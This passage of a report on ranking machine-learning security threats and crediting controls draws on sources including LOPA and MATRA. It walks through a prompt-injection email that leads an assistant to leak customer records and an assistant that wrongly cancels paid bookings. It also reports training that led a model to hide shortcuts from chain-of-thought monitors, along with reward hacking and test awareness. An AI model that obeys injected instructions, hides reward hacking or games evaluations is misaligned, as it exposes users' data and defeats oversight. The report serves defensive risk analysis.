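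|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 and 0 | 0 and 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 and 0 | None | 0 | 0 |

Pairing each substitute with a specific mandatory control prevents one strong substitute from replacing every mandatory control at once. Without that pairing, good monitoring might hide the absence of both access control and data checks.

Huang and colleagues checked their rules with a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples. It found none in 302 checks, which established, among other things, that raising a control's score can never make an attack more feasible. But the proof applies only to a fixed list of controls. If an organisation lists a first compensating control as an acceptable defence for a mitigation that had none, the score for that group of controls changes from 3 to the new control's score, possibly 0, which can make an unchanged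 system look less secure.

### Five projects before and after hardening

Huang and colleagues tested the framework on specific versions of five open-source projects. KServe, vLLM and TorchServe are tools for running models, Ultralytics is computer-vision software, and the fifth project is a small example that deploys a classifier for cassava leaves. They used the 15 of the framework's 62 controls that could be evidenced in a public code repository. These 15 controls relate to 54 attack techniques.

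One scheme sets the impact of every technique to 2, multiplies it by the technique's feasibility, and adds up the results. With 54 techniques and a maximum feasibility of 3, the highest possible total is 54 × 3 × 2 = 324. The total is then recalculated as if each project had fully implemented a common set of up to eight controls, including vulnerability scanning, fixed software versions and an incident response plan.

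| Project | Total before | Total after | Fall | Techniques at feasibility 3, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 7% | 19 and 19 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 9% | 25 and 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 14% | 42 and 38 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 14% | 30 and 25 |
| Cassava example | 324 | 266 | 18% | 54 and 43 |

The totals fell by 7% to 18%, but the highest score for any one technique stayed at 6 in every project. In KServe, all of the improvement came from seven techniques whose feasibility fell from 1 to 0. The 19 techniques tied at the top of its list kept their scores, so a team deciding what to fix first would still see the same tie. Huang and colleagues attribute the remaining high scores to missing core controls that the hardening did not include. The hardening did not change query limits or abuse detection, for example.

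The result also depends on the rule for combining controls. Under a strict rule that made every control mandatory, all five projects scored 324 both before and after hardening. Each technique had at least one core mitigation with a control still at 0, and under this rule one control at 0 cancels all the others. KServe, which had several controls in place, therefore got the same score as the cassava example, which had none. Under a permissive rule that counted only the strongest control in each mitigation, the totals fell by 10% to 23%. Huang and colleagues suggest first trying a rule on several representative projects and treating it as too strict if, in most of them, it gives more than about 90% of techniques the highest feasibility.

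They also made real changes to copies of KServe and vLLM, adding an automatic inventory of software components and a security scan of the code. One technique in each project moved from feasibility 1 to 0. This lowers the totals by only about 1%, but an auditor can trace the change to particular files.

The totals probably overstate the feasibility of attacks on these projects. Much of the evidence for an organisation's controls, such as internal reviews and response drills, never appears in a public repository, and the framework treats missing evidence as a missing control. Assessors may also disagree about how to interpret the evidence. The tests did not account for propagation. They gave every technique the same impact, so one that could corrupt several models counted the same as one that could produce a single wrong answer. In normal use, the system's owner would choose an impact from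 0 to 3 for each technique and could include later effects in that score.

### Updating a success rate

FRAME, the scheme that takes success rates from published experiments, can recalculate its ranking after an organisation adds a defence. Shapira and colleagues demonstrate this with adversarial retraining, in which engineers train the model on deceptive inputs with the correct labels so that it learns to resist them. Each attack in the scheme has a yes-or-no marker for whether retraining is known to reduce it. If the answer is yes, the new score is

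new score = old score × success rate after retraining

If an attack scores 6.0 and succeeds 30% of the time after retraining, its new score is 1.8. For the model that scores product reviews, the scores of the two evasion attacks fell from 5.984 and 5.593 to 1.795 and 1.678. The scores for extraction and for slowing the system down did not change, so those attacks moved to the top of the ranking, with a highest score of 2.849.

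Crediting a defence only against the attacks it affects is sound, but the formula counts attack success twice. It multiplies the old score by the success rate after retraining, although the old score already includes the rate before retraining. If retraining has no effect and an attack still succeeds 80% of the time, its score should stay at 6.0, but the formula lowers it to 4.8.

A consistent update would replace the old rate with the new one:

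new score = old score × (success rate after / success rate before)

With a rate of 80% before and after, the score stays at 6.0. If the rate falls from 90% to 30%, the score becomes 2.0 instead of 1.8. (This version works for attacks with only one mode. If an attack can be digital or physical, the assessor should replace the rate for each mode before combining the two likelihoods.)

The new ranking for the review model would probably stay the same after the correction. A score of 5.984 out of 10 is possible only if the original success rate was at least 60%, because neither feasibility nor impact can exceed 1. With a success rate of 30% after retraining, the corrected score for the leading evasion attack lies between 1.8 and 3.0. The attack would stay in first place only if the original rate was below about 63%. The error matters more when a defence is weak, because the published formula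 then overstates the defence's effect the most.

### When another route stays open

Even a control that works perfectly can leave the risk unchanged if the attacker has another way in. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by attaching each control to particular paths in an attack tree. The tree starts with a harm to the business, divides it into objectives the attacker must achieve, and lists the paths to each objective.

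The assessor gives each path a likelihood of low, moderate or high. This combines the attacker's ability to use the path with the residual likelihood of success, which is the chance that the attempt works despite the existing controls. Two rules then combine the paths. For each objective, the assessor takes the highest likelihood, because an attacker will choose the easiest path. Across objectives, the assessor takes the lowest, because the attack needs all of them:

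likelihood of harm = lowest, across objectives, of the highest path likelihood

The last step combines likelihood and impact into a risk score from 1 to 9.

Van hamme and colleagues tried the method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, read files and send messages. In their scenario, a developer who runs an online booking service uses the assistant to answer customers' emails and query the company's database. A malicious customer hides instructions in an email to obtain other customers' records. The attack has two objectives, manipulating the assistant and getting the data out. Both have a high likelihood and the impact is high, so the risk score is 9.

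The developer could run the assistant's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment without network access. This stops the commands from sending data out, but the risk stays at 9 because the assistant's messaging functions run outside the sandbox and can still do so. Adding a list of approved email recipients and a filter on outgoing messages makes data unlikely to get out by any remaining route, so that likelihood falls to low and the risk falls to 3. The likelihood of manipulation stays high because the assistant has to read customers' emails to do its job.

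The method gives the sandbox no credit because it counts only the easiest path. Bitton and colleagues' formula for alternative paths would give it some. Under that formula, two independent paths that each have a likelihood of 0.5 combine to 0.75, and closing one lowers this to 0.5. If only the easiest path counts, the likelihood is 0.5 before and after. The formula fits an attacker who tries both paths, while counting only the easiest fits one who knows which path will work best and uses only that one. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate the risk when several moderate paths interact, and they recommend also looking at the full set of open paths.

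Two other scenarios involve the same database. In one, a competitor manipulates the assistant into overloading it. In the other, the developer asks the assistant to cancel old unpaid bookings, and it cancels paid ones too by mistake.

| Harm | No added controls | Sandbox | Controls aimed at the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' records leak | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| The database is overloaded | 9 | 9 | 3 |
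| Booking records are corrupted by mistake | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The sandbox helps with none of the three harms. The records can still leak through the messaging functions, and the other two harms require only access to the database, which the assistant needs to be useful. Limits on resource-heavy queries prevent the overload. Read-only access prevents the mistaken cancellations, but it also blocks the developer's legitimate request, so having a person confirm each change may be more practical.

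The score of 6 for the accident is probably too high, because each scenario takes the worst impact from any source, and a deliberate attack on the booking records would have a high impact. Van hamme and colleagues rate accidental corruption as moderate, which would give a risk of 4 without controls and 2 with read-only access. With that rating, the accident would rank below the other two harms once all the controls are in place, instead of tying with them at 3.

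The likelihoods in MATRA are expert judgements on a coarse scale, and the case study covers a single agent. Van hamme and colleagues note that MATRA may need to be extended for systems of several agents, where attacks can spread between agents. For a system like the shop's, the equivalent would be to follow each path from the feature store to every model that reads it.

### The shop checks its training data

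Microsoft's recommended controls for training data include verifying each dataset with a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes when the data change) before use and having management approve every change. These controls suit a fixed dataset better than the shop's feature store, which changes with every order.

Suppose the shop instead keeps a separate log of staff decisions and customers' disputes. Before each retraining, an automatic job compares the labels in the feature store with this log and blocks any that do not match. The check misses false labels on payments that nobody has reviewed or disputed, so the team estimates that it stops 70% of tampering. The score for poisoning falls to

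4.09 × (1 − 0.7) = 1.23

Evasion stays at 2.13 because the check doesn't stop a fraudster from testing made-up payments on the prediction service. Evasion now ranks first. The 70% figure doesn't have to be exact, since any check that stops more than about 48% of tampering would reverse the order.

The calculation counts the check only once. The 0.35 likelihood for the poisoning step describes how well such attacks work in general, before accounting for the shop's comparison of its labels with a log. If the team had already lowered that likelihood because of the check, it should not also multiply by 0.3.

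It matters more which models the check protects. The score of 4.09 includes 9 impact points for each of the three models that use the feature store. If the job runs only before the fraud classifier retrains, the other two models still learn from the corrupted data. The remaining impact is then 9 × 0.3 + 18 = 20.7 points:

| Where the check runs | Poisoning | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 4.09 | 2.13 |
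| Before the fraud classifier retrains | 3.14 | 2.13 |
| Before any of the three models retrains | 1.23 | 2.13 |

The same check changes the ranking only if it runs before the harm spreads to several models. A team that multiplied the whole score by 0.3 without looking at where the job runs would mistakenly rank evasion first.

The score still depends on what access the attacker starts with. For an employee who can already write to the feature store, poisoning all three models scores 0.35 × 27 = 9.45 without the check. If the check works equally well against employees, the score falls to 2.84, which is still higher than the score for evasion. The check does not reduce the risk that an intruder copies customers' addresses from the store, because copying changes no labels.

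The team also has to count the controls against evasion. If the shop limits queries to its prediction service, and this stops half of all evasion attempts, the score for evasion falls from 2.13 to 1.07. Poisoning, at 1.23, is then narrowly first again. If the team had counted only the controls against poisoning, it would have wrongly ranked evasion first.

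## How far should a control lower a threat's rank?

The shop's check on its training labels lowers the score for poisoning from 4.09 to 1.23 because the team assumes the check stops 70% of tampering. If the intruder who breaks into the feature store can also disable the check, the score should stay at 4.09. Engineers at chemical plants and fuel depots face the same question, and they have strict rules for deciding how much an alarm or a shut-off valve lowers the risk of an accident.

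### When a safeguard earns credit

Many of these engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method from the 1990s. The analyst starts with an initiating event, something that could cause an accident if nothing stopped it, and estimates how often it happens. The next step multiplies that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed:

accident frequency = frequency of initiating event × failure probability 1 × failure probability 2 × …

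If the result exceeds the target, the organisation considers adding or improving a safeguard, and the analyst repeats the calculation (Chambers, 2020, *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*).

*LOPA*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), lists three tests a safeguard must pass to count in this formula. It must be effective, meaning that it prevents the accident when it works as designed. It must be independent of the initiating event and of the components of other safeguards. It must also be auditable, so that someone can confirm its effectiveness and independence from documented evidence. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, a talk from Britain's safety regulator, adds that an effective safeguard has to detect the danger, decide what to do and do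 it. Companies often claim credit for detection alone. By this standard, a monitoring system that records an attack in a log nobody reads gets no credit.

The 2020 paper shows why independence matters, using a petrol tank like the one that overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005 and caused an explosion. An automatic gauge measures the level in the tank and sounds an alarm when the level gets too high. The alarm can help if an operator opens the valves to the wrong tank, but not if the gauge sticks, because the alarm relies on the gauge.

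In the example, operators choose the wrong tank once in 200 fillings and there are 50 fillings a year, which gives 0.25 mistakes a year. The industry standard does not let analysts assume that ordinary control equipment such as the gauge fails less often than about 0.088 times a year. It also limits the credit for the alarm to a failure probability of 0.1. With these figures, and no other safeguards, the two events compare as follows:

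| Initiating event | Frequency per year | Accidents per year if the alarm gets credit against both | Accidents per year if it gets credit only where it is independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tank | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Stuck gauge | 0.088 | 0.0088 | 0.088 |

The stuck gauge ranks second if the analyst credits the alarm against both events, and first if the analyst applies the independence test. If the target were 0.1 accidents a year, each event would meet it separately, but together they would exceed it, at 0.113. Chambers therefore recommends adding up all the credible events that lead to the same accident.

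Primatech, a consultancy, says mistakes in deciding which safeguards deserve credit are common. The shop's label check, for example, is independent of the break-in only if the web server cannot write to the log of staff decisions and disputes. If it can, an intruder who takes over the server can make the two sets of labels agree, so the check deserves no credit against that intruder. It might still deserve credit against an employee who can write to the feature store but not to the log. The check also misses 30% of tampering even when it works as designed, so a strict analyst would not call it effective. The team can address this by treating the 30% as a failure probability, as in the score of 1.23.

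### Controls that stop working unnoticed

The 70% figure also assumes that the check is running. Some failures are obvious immediately, but others stay hidden until someone needs the failed part. AIChE gives the example of a shut-off valve that sticks open. The plant runs normally, so nobody knows that the valve would not close in an emergency.

For equipment that fails in this way, Chambers gives a simple formula:

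average failure probability = rate of undetected failures × time between tests / 2

The formula divides by 2 because a fault that appears at a random moment between two tests goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. Suppose the shop's label check silently stops working once every two years, perhaps because an engineer renames a column in the database. If the team tests it once a year, the formula gives 0.5 × 1 / 2 = 0.25, so the check is broken a quarter of the time. Overall, it then stops only 52.5% of tampering, and the score for poisoning is 1.94 instead of 1.23. With monthly tests, the check is broken about 2% of the time and the score is 1.29.

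Testing this control means planting false labels in a copy of the data and checking that the job blocks them. Such tests are easy to put off. *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals*, a conference paper on chemical plants, notes that companies usually settle effectiveness and independence during the analysis but often ignore auditability until someone has to do an audit.

### Two controls with a shared weakness

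Suppose two controls each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Now suppose that a fifth of each control's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a stolen administrator's password. The shared cause disables both controls 2% of the time, and each control also fails for its own reasons 8% of the time. The chance that both fail is then

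0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264

or about 2.6%. Assuming independence would understate the risk by a factor of 2.6.

Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of each control's failures that have a shared cause, and p is the probability that a control fails:

chance that both fail = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both fail, if each fails 10% of the time | Both fail, if each fails 1% of the time |
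|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.06% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 0.21% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.50% |
| 100% | 10% | 1% |

Assuming that controls fail independently understates the risk more as the controls get better. With β at 20%, the assumption understates the risk by a factor of 2.6 for the weaker pair and about 21 for the stronger one. Adding more controls with the same weakness also helps less than it seems to. A third control that fails 10% of the time would lower the chance of total failure to 0.1% if all three were independent, but only to about 2.1% if the same password could disable them all.

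The beta-factor model suits machines, which break by chance, but attackers look for a single weakness, such as a shared password, that defeats every control at once. The share of failures with a common cause (β) can therefore be much higher during an attack than in the maintenance records. An assessor who estimates β from past breakdowns will probably set it too low.

The shop's team might add a second check that tests each newly trained model on payments from the log before deployment. If this check also misses 30% of tampering and the two are independent, 9% gets past both and poisoning scores 0.37. But both checks rely on the same log, so both miss any payment that nobody has reviewed or disputed. If they miss exactly the same cases, the second check adds nothing and the score stays at 1.23. With the query limit in place, evasion scores 1.07, so poisoning ranks first only if the second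 check misses more than about 87% of the tampering that the first one misses. That much overlap is high but possible when both checks use the same log.

### A training error that weakened a monitor

A control can also weaken another control. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use automatic monitors to check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only what a model does. But researchers worry that changes in training could make the reasoning less informative.

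Google described such a case in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). During a training run, Google accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning for shortcuts, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended. A model can avoid this kind of penalty by giving up shortcuts, or by taking them without mentioning them in its reasoning.

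Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run, which was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the words stayed about as frequent throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

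A team that counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as their typical features, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that catches every shortcut the model mentions, and no others, would therefore have missed about four times as many at the end as at the start. Its catch rate would have fallen from 89% to 64%, so any score that still credited it with 89% would have been out of date.

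This was an accident, so it gives no estimate of how often an attacker could cause the same damage. But it does show that an error in training can weaken a control that developers rely on during monitoring, a kind of propagation that most ranking schemes leave out. The penalty and the monitor would fail LOPA's independence test because both depend on the model's written reasoning.

OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, but it found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that a later model could partly inherit misleading reasoning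 if developers use an affected model to start its training. One mistake could then weaken the monitoring of several generations of models.

### Defences that do well in fixed tests

Teams often get a figure like 70% by running a fixed list of attacks and counting how many the defence stops. Researchers who let the attacker respond to the defence have repeatedly found much weaker protection than such tests suggested. A ranking needs an estimate of how well the defence will handle an attacker who has had time to study it.

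Training can create the same problem without an attacker. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, point out that when a monitor's verdicts affect a model's rewards, a monitor that is useful early in training may later fail to detect bad behavior. They propose confining what the model learns from flagged attempts to a separate set of parameters, which developers remove after training. In their experiments with small models and simple monitors, this prevented shortcuts, including ones the monitors could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task.

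When a model knows it is being tested, its good behaviour may also be weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. OpenAI notes that this awareness has already influenced evaluation results.

An assessor can allow for this by calculating the ranking twice, once with the test result and once with a lower figure. If the shop's check stopped 80% of tampering in a fixed test, poisoning would score 0.82 and rank below evasion at 1.07. If it stopped only 60% when the attacker adapted, poisoning would score 1.64 and rank first. The team should calculate evasion's score with a lower figure too, because a fraudster can also adapt to a query limit. More crudely, an organisation could follow LOPA, which caps the credit for ordinary equipment, and set a maximum credit for any control it has tested only against a fixed list.

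### Threats that one control is holding down

A ranking by residual risk doesn't show how much a threat's score depends on its controls, even when those controls work as well as assumed. With both of the shop's controls working, poisoning scores 1.23 and evasion 1.07, so the two threats look almost equally urgent. Someone who saw only these scores might decide that poisoning was a modest problem and stop paying for the label check that keeps its score low.

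Nuclear engineers measure this dependence with risk achievement worth:

risk achievement worth = risk with the control failed / present risk

Risk achievement worth is 4.09 / 1.23 = 3.3 for the label check and poisoning, and 2.13 / 1.07 = 2.0 for the query limit and evasion. Karim and colleagues calculate their factor K in the same way, but they use it to lower a risk score, while risk achievement worth shows how much an organisation would lose if a control stopped working.

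Ratios for single threats can mislead, because a control that reduces a trivial risk from 0.5 to 0.01 would have a value of 50. Nuclear engineers normally calculate the ratio for the risk of the whole plant. The shop's team can do something similar by adding up the scores for its two threats:

| What has failed | Total risk | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.30 | 1.0 |
| Query limit | 3.36 | 1.5 |
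| Label check | 5.16 | 2.2 |
| Both | 6.22 | 2.7 |

The last row matters if one event could disable both controls, for example if they run on the same server.

Risk achievement worth does not account for how likely a control is to fail, so a control with a high value may still be very reliable. But the higher the value, the more worthwhile it is to test the control often, set an alert for when it stops working, and keep a second control that does not share its weaknesses. Even controls that many others rely on can fail, as the isolation of test agents did at OpenAI in July 2026.

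Language model developers have begun to ask what they would do without a particular control. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) reports that the company's safety researchers are preparing for the possible loss of monitoring based on written reasoning. They expect to rely next on AI control, which includes monitoring the actions of agents inside the company. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic does not rely much on monitoring reasoning for the claims in its risk report. Losing that monitoring would therefore weaken those claims less, although misbehaviour could still go unnoticed.

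### Ranking threats or ranking fixes

The threat at the top of a list is not always the best one to work on first, because it may be expensive to reduce. Kazarians and Busby, in *Use of Simplified Risk Assessment Methodology in the Process Industry*, describe LOPA as a way both to estimate risk and to identify effective improvements. These are separate tasks, and they can produce different lists. To rank fixes, a team divides the risk that each one would remove by its cost:

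value of a fix = (risk before − risk after) / cost

Suppose the shop's team is considering three fixes. A tighter query limit would take one day to set up and would stop 75% of evasion attempts instead of half. Repairing the flaw in the web server would take three days and would end poisoning by outsiders if they have no other way in. Having staff check a random sample of the orders that the classifier passes would also take three days to arrange. It would add payments to the log, and the team estimates that the label check would then stop 85% of tampering.

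| Fix | Days | Risk removed | Risk removed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter query limit | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Repair of the web server | 3 | 1.23 | 0.41 |
| Random checks by staff | 3 | 0.61 | 0.20 |

Poisoning is the bigger threat, but the fix for evasion gives the most benefit per day of work. The list of fixes is the right one for deciding how to spend a limited budget. The list of threats is better for deciding which risks are too high to accept, what a red team should attack first and where to look for new fixes. Even a serious threat would be missing from the list of fixes if it had no known remedy.

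Ranking fixes by value per day can also mislead when the fixes are large and can't be split. A team with exactly three days that started at the top of the list would tighten the query limit, removing 0.53 points of risk, and then have two days left, too few for either of the other fixes. Spending all three days on the web server would remove 1.23 points.

A fix may also reduce threats the team had not considered. The break-in that allows poisoning also lets an intruder copy customers' addresses from the feature store. If the team gives that leak 2 impact points, it scores 0.433 × 2 = 0.87. Repairing the web server would remove this risk as well, bringing the total reduction to 2.1 points, or 0.7 a day, which puts the repair ahead of the query limit.

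After each fix, the team has to recalculate the value of the remaining ones. Once the web server is safe, there is no risk of poisoning from outside left for the random checks to remove. They would still help against an employee who can write to the feature store, and the team would have to decide whether that protection is worth three days.

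## Do different assessors and schemes reach the same ranking?

The shop's latest scores, 1.23 for poisoning and 1.07 for evasion, depend on one team's judgements, and another assessor could easily judge differently. The team rated one flaw on the attacker's route to the feature store as medium complexity, which gives it a likelihood of 0.61. If a second assessor rated the complexity high, the likelihood would be 0.35, the score for poisoning would fall to 0.70, and evasion would rank first.

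Researchers have measured how much assessors agree on the inputs to a ranking and on broad severity levels, but they have rarely measured agreement on the final order of threats.

### Attribute weights and control scores

The eight experts who compared attack attributes for Bitton and colleagues reached a Kendall's W of 0.75. Kendall's W measures how similarly a group ranks the same items, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, and Bitton and colleagues consider anything above 0.6 strong. The formula is

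W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n))

where m is the number of experts and n the number of items. To find S, one adds up the ranks that each item received, then sums the squared differences between these totals and their average.

Experts can disagree seriously and still produce a W of 0.75. Suppose eight experts rank three attributes, and all put the same attribute last but split four to four over which of the other two comes first. The rank totals are 12, 12 and 24, so S is 96 and W is exactly 0.75. Bitton and colleagues used many more attributes, so their experts need not have split like this, but "strong agreement" does not rule out such a split.

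W also covers only the attribute weights. Bitton and colleagues averaged the eight sets of weights and ranked the attacks once, so W does not show whether each expert's own weights would have given the same order. A small change in the weights could reverse the order of extraction (8.0) and decision-only evasion (7.9).

In a study by Huang and colleagues, two assessors separately scored the same 15 controls in both KServe and vLLM from 0 to 3, which gave 30 pairs of scores.

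| Statistic | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 60% | The share of pairs with identical scores |
| Agreement within one level | 96.7% | The share of pairs at most one level apart |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | 0.41 | Agreement beyond chance, with every disagreement counted equally |
| Cohen's kappa, linear weights | 0.58 | The same, but a two-level gap counts twice as much as a one-level gap |
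| Cohen's kappa, quadratic weights | 0.73 | The same, but a two-level gap counts four times as much |

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Given how often each assessor used each score, they would have matched 32% of the time by chance, so the unweighted kappa is (0.60 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.41. The three kappas describe the same 30 pairs and differ only in how heavily they penalize large gaps.

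The two assessors gave the same score to 11 controls in vLLM but only 7 in KServe, and half of those 18 shared scores were 0. They disagreed most over vulnerability scanning in KServe, which one assessor scored 0 and the other 2. Disagreements were most common where documents described a practice but no file in the repository proved that anyone enforced it.

Huang and colleagues argue that one-level differences are unlikely to affect the results much, but some could under their own rules. In 7 of the 12 disagreements, one assessor scored the control 0 and the other scored it higher. A core mitigation with a strength of 0 gives an attack the highest feasibility rating. For example, one assessor gave KServe's query limits a 1 and the other a 0. If these limits were the weakest part of a core mitigation, that difference could raise an attack's feasibility from 2 to 3. The comparison covered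 only the control scores, so the effect on the ranking of threats is unknown.

### Severity bands

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) comes closer to measuring agreement on threats. It studies the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard that lets AI agents make purchases. Eight people from universities and industry rated threats to the protocol on 21 factors. The researchers then calculated the scores and assigned severity levels, so any disagreement came from the ratings and not from arithmetic. All eight people rated the same five threats, and each also rated one of two batches of ten, which gave 120 ratings of 25 threats.

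Two people who rated the same threat put it in the same severity band 92.3% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98. Gwet's AC2, which also corrects for chance but is less affected when most ratings fall in one band, was 0.98. Both coefficients count neighbouring bands as partial agreement. The wide interval for alpha is a reason not to rely on AC2 alone.

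Because the raters worked independently, their agreement is good evidence that people can apply a detailed rubric consistently. But two assessors who put every threat in the same band can still disagree about which of ten medium threats to deal with first.

Agreement may also be lower outside such a controlled exercise. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) reports a survey of 196 people who use CVSS, the industry scale for software flaws. In a follow-up with 59 of them, 68% rated the severity of the same flaws differently the second time.

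Assessors sometimes disagree more about the level of scores than about their order. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared five language models with human experts on 18 questions. The models' ratings tended to rise and fall with the experts', but the models mostly gave scores from 1 to 3 and the experts from 3 to 5. If a team had a model score half its threats and a person score the rest, the model's half would rank lower even if those threats were equally dangerous.

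In *An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026), an AI system's severity labels matched those of three practitioners in 18 of 21 cases. All three mismatches involved medium severity, where the practitioners also disagreed most with each other. The researchers did not calculate agreement among the practitioners, so it is hard to say whether the system did better or worse than another practitioner would.

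Assessors can also agree because a scheme gives the threats similar scores. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied four general scoring systems, including DREAD and CVSS, to 56 attacks on language models and found little variation in the scores. This may be partly because they averaged scores from three language models and rounded the result, which tends to reduce variation, although they also reviewed the models' reasoning by hand.

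### Approval of a finished list

Shapira and colleagues asked people to judge rankings that FRAME had already produced. Developers and researchers who worked on six systems filled in FRAME's questionnaire, then said whether the top-ranked attacks were the most significant risks. They generally agreed, though for a system that ranks product photos they agreed only on the top three. Three outside experts then read each system's description and FRAME's results, discussed them, and gave a joint score for accuracy. The six scores ranged from 8 to 10 out of 10 and averaged 9.

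These marks show that informed readers found the lists reasonable. Everyone saw FRAME's answer before giving their own, so the marks can't show whether they would have produced the same lists unaided. The system owners had also told FRAME how serious each kind of harm would be. An owner who rates manipulated results as the worst harm will tend to get a list headed by attacks that manipulate results, and is then likely to approve of it.

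The form of the answers also hides disagreement. An owner who agrees that the five listed attacks are the biggest risks may still disagree with their order, which is one of 120 possible. The experts gave a joint mark, which does not show whether one of them had doubts. They did not mark any alternative list, and one with poisoning and evasion swapped might also have earned a 9.

The experts did not rate every attack as highly relevant. For a system that rates how well products match a search, they gave the fifth attack on the list, which reconstructs training data, an average relevance score of only 2 out of 10. FRAME had also given it a low score, 1.468.

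A stronger test would give each expert the system's description and an unordered list of attacks to rank independently. The researchers would then compare the experts' rankings with each other and with FRAME's. The comparison among experts matters because no scheme can closely match all of them if their rankings differ widely.

### Why the schemes order the same attacks differently

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that two organisations can appear to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers. It compares this to environmental, social and governance ratings of companies. Ratings from six agencies had correlations of only 0.38 to 0.71, and 38% of the divergence came from differences in what the agencies chose to assess.

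The schemes for machine learning differ in similar ways. Bitton and colleagues put extraction first, closely followed by evasion, with poisoning well behind. In the starter matrix from Microsoft's *AI risk assessment*, multiplying likelihood by impact puts evasion first and leaves extraction and poisoning tied. FRAME gives a different order for each system. The table shows the highest score for each family of attack:

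| System assessed with FRAME | Evasion | Poisoning | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile network traffic | 5.542 | 7.0 | Outside the top five |
| Satellite beams | 7.389 | 6.41 | Outside the top five |
| Product photos | 7.48 | 4.694 | 2.682 |
| Product relevance | 5.984 | 3.655 | Outside the top five |
| Email security | 7.48 | Outside the top five | Outside the top five |
| Product reviews | 5.984 | Outside the top five | 2.682 |

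Evasion ranks above extraction in every row, the reverse of the order in Bitton and colleagues' table. Asaf Shabtai of Ben-Gurion University is an author of both schemes, so rival schools of thought do not explain the difference.

The rankings differ partly because the schemes assume different attackers. Poisoning ranks first for the mobile network because the attacker controls phones whose traffic data goes into retraining, and so can add to the training set just by using the network. Bitton and colleagues treat write access to training data as something an attacker must work to obtain. Shapira and colleagues kept the questionnaire answers confidential, so readers cannot check which answers placed poisoning below the top five for email and product reviews.

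Much of the remaining gap is because Bitton and colleagues' experts gave more weight to access than to the damage an attack does.

Where extraction ranks depends mainly on which harms an assessor counts. Microsoft's matrix rates its impact as low, which makes sense if the only loss is a copy of the model. But Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reports that stealing a model was not the attacker's final goal and led to evasion. By that reasoning, some of the harm from evasion should also count toward extraction.

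Changing one assumption at a time in Microsoft's matrix has a similar effect. With low, medium and high worth 1, 2 and 3, the scores are:

| Assumption | Evasion | Poisoning | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood × impact, as published | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| The attacker's own data feeds retraining, so poisoning has a high likelihood | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Only the likelihood counts | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Theft leads to evasion, so extraction has a medium impact | 6 | 3 | 6 |

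Poisoning ranks first in the second row, as it does in FRAME's ranking for the mobile network, and last in the third, as it does in Bitton and colleagues' ranking. A team with two conflicting rankings should look for differences of this kind before averaging them. If the rankings answer different questions, their average may not answer either one.

### The trouble with multiplying levels

The numbers 1, 2 and 3 in that table are a choice. Levels such as low, medium and high are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. Multiplying scores treats a severity of 6 as exactly twice as bad as a severity of 3, when it is worse but not necessarily twice as bad.

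When assessors using FMEA multiply severity, occurrence and detectability, very different failures can get the same score. A failure with scores of 9, 2 and 5 gets 90, and so does one with scores of 3, 6 and 5, though the first might kill someone and the second might be a fairly common nuisance. Ties are frequent because the 1,000 possible combinations of three scores from 1 to 10 produce only 120 different products.

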